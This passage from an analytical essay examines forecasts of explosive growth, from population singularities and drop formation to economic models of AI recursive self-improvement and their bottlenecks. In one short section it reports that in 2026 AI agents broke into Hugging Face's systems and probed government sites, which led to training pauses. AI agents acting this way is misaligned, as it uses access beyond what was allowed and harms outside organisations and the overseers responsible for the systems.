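The roadmaps made Moore's forecast partly self-fulfilling, but a forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. Popper called any influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the king whose father brought about a prophecy by trying to escape it. Popper's example was a forecast that share prices would rise for three days and then fall. Investors who believed it would sell on the third day, making prices fall early and the forecast wrong. People react to forecasts and planets do not, but this difference alone may not rule out laws of social change.

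Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it, as long as the forecaster knows how they react and the reaction changes smoothly. Suppose that population would grow by 3% a year without a published forecast, and that each percentage point in the forecast leads people to reduce growth by half a point. A forecast of 3% would produce growth of 1.5%, and a forecast of 1% would produce 2.5%, but a forecast of 2% would be correct because it would produce growth of 2%.

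The method fails if the reaction is abrupt. Suppose instead that the government leaves growth at 3% when the forecast is 2% or less, but cuts it to 1% when the forecast is higher. Then every public forecast is wrong. Policies that come into force at a threshold have this effect, and they are a natural response to forecasts of explosive growth.

Von Foerster and colleagues wanted their 1960 forecast to fail. The birth rate has since fallen about as far as they urged, but this is poor evidence that their warning caused the decline. Fertility fell in many countries for reasons that had little to do with world population, such as education and lower child mortality. Even where forecasts clearly influenced policy, their effect is hard to isolate. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced China's one-child policy partly to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had adopted European mathematical models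 of population. But the average number of children per Chinese woman had already fallen from almost six to fewer than three in the 1970s, before the policy began.

The pauses in AI training in 2026 are a more recent case of people interrupting growth. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI stopped more of its training and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026).

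These pauses were mainly reactions to incidents, so they are not clear examples of a self-defeating forecast. But they show that developers can interrupt the feedback on purpose, which counts against premise 5. A short pause has little effect on the curve, though. If capability doubles every four months, a complete two-week halt leaves it only about 8% lower than it would have been. To change the long-run outcome, a pause would have to last longer, recur or lead to different methods.

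### The case for regularities in history

History may still have laws. Peter Turchin, who began as a population ecologist, has argued since the early 2000s that historians should test mathematical theories against data as other scientists do. He calls this field cliodynamics, after Clio, the muse of history. He answers Popper's point about a single process by noting that there have been hundreds of states and empires, so a theory based on some of them can be tested on the rest.

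In 2018, Turchin and colleagues compared 414 societies from 30 regions over the last ten thousand years. They scored each society on nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of government and systems of writing and money. A single underlying scale accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Societies on different continents, with little or no contact, had developed similar combinations of features, which would be surprising if history had no general patterns.

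He also forecast in *Nature* in 2010 that political instability in the United States was likely to rise and to peak around 2020, because wages were stagnating, public debt was growing and too many people were competing for elite positions. The following decade was turbulent. One successful forecast of a loosely defined outcome is modest evidence, though most theories of history have less.

If Turchin is right, Popper was wrong to rule out a theoretical science of history, but that doesn't support a law of explosive growth. The regularities Turchin finds in agrarian states are mostly cycles of two or three centuries, in which population and the number of elites grow until the state breaks down. A scale that describes how features of societies correlate also doesn't imply that every society moves up it, let alone at an increasing speed.

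### Competition and inevitability

Someone could reject laws of history and still think that competition makes explosive growth unavoidable, because if one company or country declines to develop a powerful technology, another will develop it and gain the advantage. The political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a careful form of this view in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that people make real choices about technology, but that over long periods military and economic competition favours the societies whose choices make them stronger. The result can therefore be much the same whatever particular people choose.

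Some historical evidence supports the view that technological growth follows a law. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. Removing one inventor would usually have caused only a short delay. In the nineteenth century, countries that did not adopt modern weapons and industry often lost wars to those that did.

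The strength of the argument depends on how many competitors there are and how independently they decide. Suppose each of ten developers has an 80% chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. With only three developers, it is 49%. If all ten follow the same treaty, depend on the same supplier or react to the same accident, they may well hold back together, and the chance that at least one goes ahead could be as low as 20%. Advanced chips currently depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, so AI developers are far from independent in this respect.

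Restraint has also sometimes worked despite intense competition. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and most countries later agreed to ban such weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly broke that agreement on a huge scale, so the example is mixed evidence. Nearly every country stopped producing the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which was easier because substitutes were available and violations were relatively easy to detect.

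Competition may well make it very hard for anyone to stop the development of a technology. But it affects the amount of research effort, and premise 2 is about the returns to that effort. Chipmakers competed fiercely for half a century, and their eighteenfold increase in research effort only kept transistor density growing at a constant rate.

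## What an infinity in an idealised model means

A growth equation can be accurate over a limited range without being a law of nature. But if it gives an infinite population, at least one of its assumptions must be false. Whether the rest of the curve can be trusted at all depends on which assumption is false and how much the error affects the curve before it reaches infinity.

### Idealisation, approximation and error

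A stone dropped from a bridge speeds up by about 9.8 metres per second every second. This is an approximation if it describes a real stone early in its fall, because air slows the stone slightly. An idealisation instead describes an imaginary stone falling through a vacuum. The philosopher John Norton drew this distinction in *Approximation and Idealization* (2012). The distinction matters because the imaginary system can have properties that the real one does not share even roughly. A raindrop that fell two kilometres through a vacuum would hit the ground at about 200 metres per second, but real raindrops never fall much faster than 9.

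An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood, unlike an error such as the reversed condition for collapse in the city-growth paper. Correcting an error improves a model for every purpose, whereas removing an idealisation makes the model harder to use and may not change the answer. The astrophysicist Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, recalls the joke about a physicist who begins studying a cow by assuming it is spherical. He sees nothing wrong with this if the physicist adds detail when the simple version fails. Biologists he has worked with tend to refuse even to discuss such models, and he thinks either side can be right, depending on the context.

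You can judge an idealisation by replacing it with a more realistic assumption and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Singular growth models usually contain four idealisations.

| Assumption | What is usually the case | Effect on the singularity of dropping the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback is continuous | Each round takes time | It disappears if rounds have a minimum length |
| Inputs are unlimited | Land, energy or materials run short | Growth levels off or collapses first |
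| Returns are fixed | The growth exponent changes with the level | It remains only if returns stay strong at high levels |
| One number describes the system | Population, technology and capital change separately | It may disappear, or appear where there was none |

The case in the last row can favour an explosion. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (Hüsler and Sornette, 2011) gives an example with two quantities, technology and the labour force. Each would grow exponentially if the other were fixed. When each speeds up the other, both reach infinity in finite time. With the paper's numbers, technology ends up with a growth exponent of 1.75.

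So the infinity is fragile, but rapid growth before it may not be, as in the earlier example with damping.

### How a drop breaks off

When a drop breaks off from a tap, the equations describing it diverge, but the real physical quantities stay finite. Before it falls, the drop hangs by a neck of liquid. As surface tension squeezes the neck, the pressure inside rises and drives liquid out, which narrows the neck further.

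The physicist Jens Eggers worked out how this ends. In Eggers's *Theory of Drop Formation*, the neck's smallest radius falls to zero in finite time, while the curvature of the surface and the speed of the liquid become infinite. Close to the break,

radius = 0.03·(γ/η)·(time left)

where γ is the surface tension and η the viscosity. The radius falls at a constant rate, so 1/radius, which measures the curvature around the neck, follows the power-law equation with a growth exponent of 2.

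The infinities arise because the equations treat the liquid as a continuous substance instead of a collection of molecules. Eggers, in *Hydrodynamic Singularities*, calls them the price of an enormous simplification. For a liquid about fifty times as viscous as water, the neck's radius shrinks by roughly 4 centimetres a second, which gives this timetable:

| Radius of neck | Time left | Speed of liquid (first row = 1) | Effects missing from the equations |
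|---|---|---|---|
| 10 micrometres | 250 microseconds | 1 | Negligible |
| 0.5 micrometres | 12.5 microseconds | 4.5 | Random molecular motion can destabilise the thread |
| 50 nanometres | 1.25 microseconds | 14 | Short-range forces between molecules begin to matter |
| 1 nanometre | 25 nanoseconds | 100 | Random molecular motion drives the pinching |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | There is no longer a liquid surface to describe |

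The last stage begins near the thermal length, √(k_B·T/γ), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At this length, usually about a nanometre, the energy of random molecular motion is comparable to the surface energy. Eggers's *Dynamics of nanojets* explains why such motion breaks the thread. A fluctuation that thickens the neck adds mass there and slows further movement, while one that thins it removes mass and speeds movement up, so on average the fluctuations push the thread towards breaking. The radius is then proportional to the time left before breaking, raised to the power 0.418, and surface tension becomes irrelevant.

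Experiments and simulations support this account. *Effects of thermal fluctuations in the fragmentation of a nano-ligament* (2018) cites an experiment in which thermal fluctuations became dominant as the neck's width approached the thermal length. *Fluctuation-driven dynamics of liquid nano-threads with external hydrodynamic perturbations* (2024) describes simulations of individual molecules in which the liquid near the break forms two cones that meet at their tips, instead of the long neck seen at larger scales.

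The idealised equations nevertheless work extremely well until shortly before the liquid breaks. In *A brief history of drop formation*, Eggers compares them with photographs of a jet of glycerol, the last taken 46 microseconds before it broke. The calculated outline matches the jet's shape around the neck, although the theory has no adjustable parameters. The equations work again once the liquid has separated into two pieces. Because the molecular effects act only in a tiny region for a very short time, two liquids with the same density, viscosity and surface tension break in the same way at any visible scale.

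Some singularities in fluid models lead to false predictions. When a drop spreads across a table, equations that treat the liquid as continuous give infinite friction at its moving edge, which implies that the drop should stop spreading. Real drops spread, and Eggers concludes that continuum mechanics alone cannot resolve the problem. The molecular details that the equations omit affect the motion of the whole drop. We therefore have to establish for each system whether an idealisation is harmless.

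### The date as a deadline

One can infer that an infinity will really occur only if every idealisation is exactly true at every level. That is absurd for population, because the 1960 curve reaches one person per square metre of land about ten hours before its final date and then keeps rising.

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, took singularities more seriously, as "mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" that signal an abrupt regime change, like water freezing. From population, world output and stock indices, they estimated a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted the peak in population growth around 1970 as a sign that the transition had begun.

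If a quantity cannot become infinite, an equation that makes it infinite in 2052 must fail before then, even if it has been accurate so far. How much earlier it fails depends on the level at which growth first meets a limit. On a curve of the form C/(T − t), the quantity reaches a limit at twice its present level when half the time between now and T has passed, and a limit at 10,000 times its present level when all but a ten-thousandth of that time has passed.

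A drop's neck has to shrink 10,000-fold, from 10 micrometres to a nanometre, before random molecular motion takes over, so the calculated time of breakup is almost exactly right. The limits on population growth were much closer. The United Nations' projected peak of 10.3 billion is less than four times the population of 1960, and the 1960 curve passes it in 2009. Even if that ceiling had been the only limit, growth would have had to slow well before 2009.

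Johansen and Sornette describe the 80 years between the peak in population growth and their critical date as about 4% of the two thousand years they studied. For anyone planning schools or pensions, that is a very large error. The date is also poorly determined. Johansen and Sornette found that curves ending in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the recent acceleration in population, and when they let the date vary freely, the best fit was 2078. They then added oscillations to the curve to determine the date more precisely, but acknowledged that an extra adjustable quantity was bound to improve the fit.

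The point where an equation fails also need not mark a dramatic change. The percentage growth rate could stop rising, leaving ordinary exponential growth. Sometimes there is no transition at all, because the model was wrong from the start. Hut's example is the early picture of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus like planets. According to the physics of the time, the electrons should have radiated away their energy and crashed into the nucleus in far less than a second, with an infinitely strong attraction at the end. Real atoms do nothing unusual at the predicted moment. The singularity showed that physicists needed a different theory, which turned out to be quantum mechanics.

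Bellina and colleagues object that simple growth models cannot predict a regime change because they leave out the limiting factors that would cause it. They consider the singularity date "practically unrelated" to any slowdown. This goes a little too far, because the date is still a deadline for the change if the equation is otherwise accurate. But they are right that the equation doesn't identify the change's cause or timing. They also warn against being impressed by near misses. One fit to output per person gave a singularity in 2005, and they regard its closeness to the 2008 financial crisis as a coincidence.

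Hüsler and Sornette's later study has the same difficulty. They found that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was probably growing faster than exponentially and took this as a sign of a drastic change to come. The change could be a switch to other energy sources or an economic collapse caused by a damaged climate, and the curve would look the same before either. They also concluded that population growth had nearly settled at a steady 1% a year, though it has since slowed further.

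They defend the general approach by pointing to phase transitions, such as melting, which physicists describe successfully with singularities. But physicists have a tested theory of the molecules that links the singularity to the transition, while economists and demographers have no comparable theory linking a fitted date to a change in society.

### Accurate until something intervenes

Sandberg and Ord make the more modest claim that a singular model may describe growth well until some factor outside it takes over. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that hyperbolic growth will probably stop being a good description sooner than exponential growth would, but not necessarily at a lower level of the growing quantity. A hyperbolic curve that is accurate for only a few years might still cover a rise of many orders of magnitude.

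The drop shows that a model can be accurate until something it omits intervenes. But a model can also match observations by chance, so this claim is informative only with a stated range and a reason to think that the omitted factors are small within it. Physicists can supply both for drops. When water falls from a pipette, the neck's radius is proportional to the time left before it breaks, raised to the power 2/3, as long as the radius is much smaller than the pipette and much larger than about 14 nanometres, where viscosity becomes important. They can calculate both limits without watching the drop break.

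Growth models rarely come with a stated range over which they should hold. A modeller could provide one by estimating, for example, the shortest time in which a new generation of machines can be built, or the output at which energy supplies would run short. A failure well within that range would then count against the model.

The opposite mistake is to reject a model just because infinity is impossible. That standard would also rule out exponential growth. Compound interest describes a bank account well, even though ten dollars earning 1% a year would grow to more dollars than there are atoms in the observable universe after about 18,000 years.

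Hut comes close to this mistake. He thinks predictions of a technological singularity are as wrong as predictions of singularities in physics, and warns against extending exponential trends such as Moore's law too far. The warning is sensible, but his argument refutes only a literal infinity, not a thousandfold improvement in technology before the trend ends.

Hüsler and Sornette say that critics of the 1960 population forecast misunderstood it by taking the singularity literally. Some of them may have, but the objection about how fast a human population can grow was sound.

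### Infinities that come from the measure

A quantity can become infinite without anything impossible happening. Suppose a machine succeeds at 90% of its tasks, and its success rate rises by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Success rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The right-hand column follows the singular equation dx/dt = 0.01x² exactly. A reader who saw only that column might expect an upheaval in year 10, while one who saw only the middle column would expect a machine that has stopped making mistakes.

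Ord borrows the term "coordinate singularity" from physics for this. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the way the description labelled points in space and time. The infinity at the black hole's centre remains under any choice of coordinates. Ord calls that kind "essential", a word that has a different meaning in pure mathematics.

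For a single growing quantity x, we can always remove the infinity by measuring 1/x instead, which falls to zero when x becomes infinite. The important question is whether the end state is possible. A success rate of 100% is possible for some tasks. But if population became infinite, land per person would fall to zero, which is just as impossible.

Ord applies this to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. If a system has a constant 7% chance of failing in each hour of work, its time horizon is about 10 hours. At 0.7% it is about 100 hours, and at zero it is infinite. Ord therefore reads an infinite horizon as perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, however long they are. Such a system might still be worse than people at learning from few examples or at original work.

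An infinite horizon could mean even less than that. If failures did not build up steadily with task length, a system that succeeded at 60% of tasks of every length would also have an infinite horizon, because its success rate would never fall to half. But real tasks that take months often require skills that short ones do not. A system that could do all of them reliably would not be infinitely capable, but it would be very important to the economy.

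Ord also doubts that a rising time horizon would by itself cause singular growth. The horizon measures how long a system can work, not how fast, so it could become infinite without a comparable fall in the generation time. He has a similar reservation about measures of computing efficiency. Unlimited computing power would solve many problems, but it might not help much in fields that lack a reliable automatic way to check answers.

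### The dispute over catastrophe theory

In the 1970s, mathematicians and scientists argued publicly about how far a theorem on sudden change applied to society. The French mathematician René Thom had studied systems that always settle at a local minimum of some quantity, as a ball settles in a valley. Slow changes in outside conditions can make a valley disappear, and the system then jumps to another. In *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis* (1972), Thom classified these jumps. With up to four such conditions, they typically take only seven basic forms, which he called elementary catastrophes. The city that loses its stable size when upkeep rises too far is an example of the simplest form.

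Christopher Zeeman, a British mathematician, applied the next simplest, the cusp, to stock market crashes, prison riots and aggression in dogs. Its resting states satisfy

x³ − ax = b

In the dog model, x is the dog's behaviour, from flight (negative) to attack (positive), b is how far rage exceeds fear, and a is high when both are strong. Suppose a is 3 and the dog is cowering. As b slowly rises, x increases gradually to −1. When b passes 2, the cowering state vanishes and x jumps to 2, so the dog suddenly attacks. It retreats again only when b falls to −2. If a is negative, the dog's behaviour changes smoothly as b changes.

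Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked such applications in *Claims and Accomplishments of Applied Catastrophe Theory*, published in *Nature* in 1977. They accepted Thom's mathematics but denied that it supported the models. The theorem requires a quantity that the system minimises, and nobody had shown that dogs, prisoners or investors minimise such a quantity. It also describes shapes only near a particular point, and allows the axes to be stretched and bent, so it cannot supply the numbers needed for a forecast. Zahler and Sussmann thought Zeeman's models appeared to succeed because their variables were loosely defined and their assumptions were convenient.

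Zeeman defended his models as hypotheses for scientists to test, and a first hypothesis can be useful even if it is crude. Thom saw the theory mainly as a language for describing and classifying forms, and did not think its value depended on numerical prediction. Other defenders pointed to successes in physics, such as Michael Berry's use of the theorem to explain caustics, the bright lines that sunlight makes on the bottom of a swimming pool.

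The answer from physics is the strongest, but it also supports the critics' main point. Light follows paths along which its travel time is stationary, meaning that a slight change of path leaves the time almost unchanged. Physics therefore already gave Berry the kind of function that Thom's theorem requires, whereas Zeeman had to assume one for the prison and the stock market. Zeeman's models could still have been right, but showing this would have required evidence from prisoners and investors, which the theorem could not provide.

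## Artificial intelligence that improves itself

Kremer's loop between people and technology weakened once richer families had fewer children. AI systems that help to design their successors could form a new loop that doesn't depend on births, because the systems are also the researchers, and each improvement makes them better at research. Good was certain in 1965 that such machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. Philosophers have since made the premises of his argument explicit, and economists have worked out a condition it depends on.

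### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the best-known version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as a human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
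2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after, absent defeaters.

Therefore there will be AI++, before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" can mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

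One of Chalmers's reasons for his first premise is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to produce it too. His second premise depends on engineers using a method they can extend to produce greater intelligence. They can usually extend software with better code or faster hardware. Having children also creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot extend that method to produce ever cleverer children.

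The argument depends most on its third premise. Chalmers supports it with a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gains keep halving instead, capability never passes a fixed ceiling, a possibility that Good's argument left open. Chalmers thinks small gains are more likely to grow than to shrink. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing, who invented a computer, from an average person, who invents nothing important.

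He also lists reasons this might not happen. Intelligence may have an upper limit, people may not be clever enough to start the process, or returns may diminish. Systems might get better at designing AI without getting better at anything else that people care about. People might also choose to stop, as some AI developers briefly did in 2026.

The conclusion is weaker than a claim that growth diverges, because AI++ is a very high but finite level. It is also qualified by "absent defeaters", which works like "other things being equal" in claims about social laws. Such phrases usually allow people to invent an exception after a prediction fails, but Chalmers names the defeaters in advance, so nobody can add one later to explain why AI++ failed to arrive.

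### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that growth in intelligence will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs very strong evidence. The comparison with Turing covers only a narrow range of ability.

One of his objections is that good ideas get harder to find, and his evidence is the 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law. But the same figures can support the case for self-improvement. Research effort grew by 6.7% a year over about 43 years, while chip density grew by about 35% a year, so each 1% of extra effort went with about 5% more density. If denser chips could have done the research themselves, and the number of researchers had risen in step with density, progress would have accelerated strongly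 even though ideas were getting harder to find. Self-improvement fails only if the difficulty of finding ideas rises too fast for a growing research workforce to offset.

Thorstad also argues that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. AI shows the same pattern on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. A tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points, whatever the starting level. But linear growth in a score can have exponential effects. If every point makes researchers 10% more productive, 15 points make them about four times as productive.

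Thorstad's remaining objections concern physical limits and bottlenecks. He is right that nobody can simply assume sustained growth, but his evidence doesn't show that growth must slow down. Whether it slows depends on the relative size of two effects that economists have tried to measure.

### The research equation

Economists usually start with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

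dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI software, and L is the amount of research labour. The other three letters are constants:

- δ sets the productivity of each researcher.
- λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. Doubling L multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. Jones took λ to be at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work.
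- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L stays the same, doubling A multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(−β), so a β of 1 halves it.

With a fixed number of researchers and β above 0, growth is slower than exponential. This changes if AI does all the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Writing L = cA gives

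dA/dt = δ·c^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. The growth exponent is therefore 1 + λ − β. Growth diverges only if this exponent is above 1, which requires the returns ratio r = λ/β to be above 1.

Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this describes an "efficiency explosion", which produces more AI researchers rather than more intelligent ones. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent.

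### Estimates of the returns ratio

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Li and colleagues' central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give a growth exponent of 1.39 and an r of 1.386.

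The table shows how much the results depend on β. It assumes that AI does all the research, that λ is 1.40 and that efficiency initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.

| Rise in efficiency | Months if β = 1.01 | Months if β = 1.40 | Months if β = 1.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9.87 | 15.0 | 15.8 |
| 1,000-fold | 15.52 | 44.9 | 53.6 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 16.57 | 89.7 | 129 |
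| Infinite | 16.65 | never | never |

With β at 1.45, growth slows from the start, but a thousandfold rise takes only nine months longer than under exponential growth.

A λ of 1.40 is surprising, since by Jones's reasoning it should be at most 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, growth would be slightly slower than exponential. λ could exceed 1 in at least two ways. Better software may improve the quality of AI researchers as well as their number, so doubling A could more than double the effective workforce. In an equation that counts only the number of researchers, this extra gain would appear as a higher λ. Large groups may also be able to specialise or attempt projects that small groups cannot.

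The separate values of λ and β are also much harder to measure than their ratio. The percentage growth rate of A in Jones's equation is δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If this rate is steady, the effect of growing research labour must exactly cancel the effect of harder ideas:

λ × (growth rate of L) = β × (growth rate of A)

So r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research labour. We can estimate this ratio from a record of steady growth, but we can't estimate λ and β separately. For example, a λ of 0.70 and a β of 0.505 would give the same r of 1.386, but a growth exponent of 1.195 instead of 1.39. With the same starting growth rate, the singularity would then come after 33 months instead of 17.

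The ratio r is also uncertain. 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report on the paper, gives central estimates from about 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data on three areas of AI research. Li and colleagues use a wider published range in their illustration, and it extends below the threshold. All these estimates describe past research, in which people did most of the work and computing power kept growing. Applying them to fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips relies on premise 4, that the same relation holds at every level and in every period.

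Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports the paper's main projection, that progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half if nothing held it back. What now takes a year would then take about five weeks. On a hyperbolic curve, the percentage growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve reaches infinity, so the rate has risen tenfold when nine-tenths of that time has passed. If that takes 18 months, the curve reaches infinity two months later. Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, but their projection depends on the equation still being accurate two months before that point.

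### The strength of the feedback today

A second group of economists reached a more cautious result two weeks earlier. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe AI research as a network in which each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by 2%, and each 1% of extra capability speeds up research by 0.3%, that loop has a strength of 0.6. If existing algorithms also help directly in finding new ones, with an elasticity of 0.5, the strengths of the two loops add up to 1.1. When the total is above 1, growth accelerates without more outside inputs, such as staff or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. In the fully automated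 version of Jones's equation, the direct loop has a strength of 1 − β and the loop through AI labour has a strength of λ, so the test is again whether λ exceeds β.

For present-day AI, they rearrange the condition into three factors and estimate two of them:

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. This is the ratio r again.
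- Capability rises by about 6.5 ECI points each time algorithmic efficiency rises 2.72-fold, which is one unit of its natural logarithm.
- The increase in research effort per ECI point is unknown.

The product has to exceed 1, so each point must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear productivity gain at the start. In a later survey, Anthropic's own staff reported a fourfold gain, or 9% per point. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

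But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the true figure is rising. If half of the fourfold gain came with the last four points, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Their paper lists estimates of 1.5-fold to tenfold improvement a year. If research inputs triple each year, those estimates imply the following thresholds.

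| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

In the last row, 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. That row probably exaggerates the return, because the tenfold estimate is from 2026, when companies were using far more AI labour in research. But the table shows that the "below the threshold" conclusion is only as reliable as a measurement that experts disagree about widely.

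### Why the two papers differ

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean infinite capability in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of progress within months. Progress can speed up that much without capability ever becoming infinite.

The two papers also describe different situations. The λ and β from Chan and colleagues apply once AI does all the research, when the workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback while people still do much of the work. In their terms, the loop's strength is now about 0.6 (1 × 0.09 × 6.5). Under full automation, with AI labour as the only input, a 1% gain in efficiency would add 1% to research effort. The last two factors would then multiply to 1, and the condition would become r above 1, as in Jones's equation.

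The remaining disagreement is therefore about r, which is roughly 1 in one paper, right at the threshold, and 1.386 in the other, above it. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary too widely to distinguish between the two values.

### Linked loops

Software is not the only thing that AI can improve. It can also help to design chips, and the money it earns can pay for more of them. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues analysed such connections in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Their general condition uses a table of elasticities like this one, with invented numbers:

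| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| Speed of hardware progress | +0.5% | +0.6% |

On its own, each technology has a growth exponent of 0.6, so its growth would keep slowing. But when both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, and together they reach infinity in finite time. The 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies growth. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1. If the cross-effects were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the eigenvalue would be 0.9 and growth would slow.

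So even if r is slightly below 1 for software alone, acceleration is still possible. Cunningham and colleagues note that a loop through the economy could work without better algorithms, if revenue from more capable AI covered the computing power needed to make it more capable still. They expect the economic loops to be slower. Companies can copy software in minutes, but chip factories and power stations take years to build. Opposition can slow these loops further, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

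### Bottlenecks

A feedback loop can also weaken as it grows. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model production as many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so the essential tasks that are hardest to improve limit growth. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay steady. But if they take over every task in research, the model can produce a singularity.

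To see why the last few tasks matter so much, suppose research consists of steps done one after another and AI speeds up some of them.

| Share of research time that AI takes over | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Even if half of the work took no time, the overall pace would only double. A similar limit can arise within software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. Progress speeds up for a while, then stalls when the other algorithm accounts for most of the computation. They call this a growth spurt.

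AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and millions of them might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to try to measure whether labour can substitute for computing power in AI research. In their basic model it could, which would allow an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. A second version assumed that useful experiments had to grow along with the largest AI models. In that version, labour and computing power were complements, so extra researchers would add little without more chips.

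Suppose research effort is L^s·E^(1−s), where L is labour, E is experimental capacity and s is labour's share. If E is fixed, divergence requires s·r to be above 1, instead of just r. With r at 1.386, labour's share has to be above about 72%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of developing models. With that share, s·r is only 0.46.

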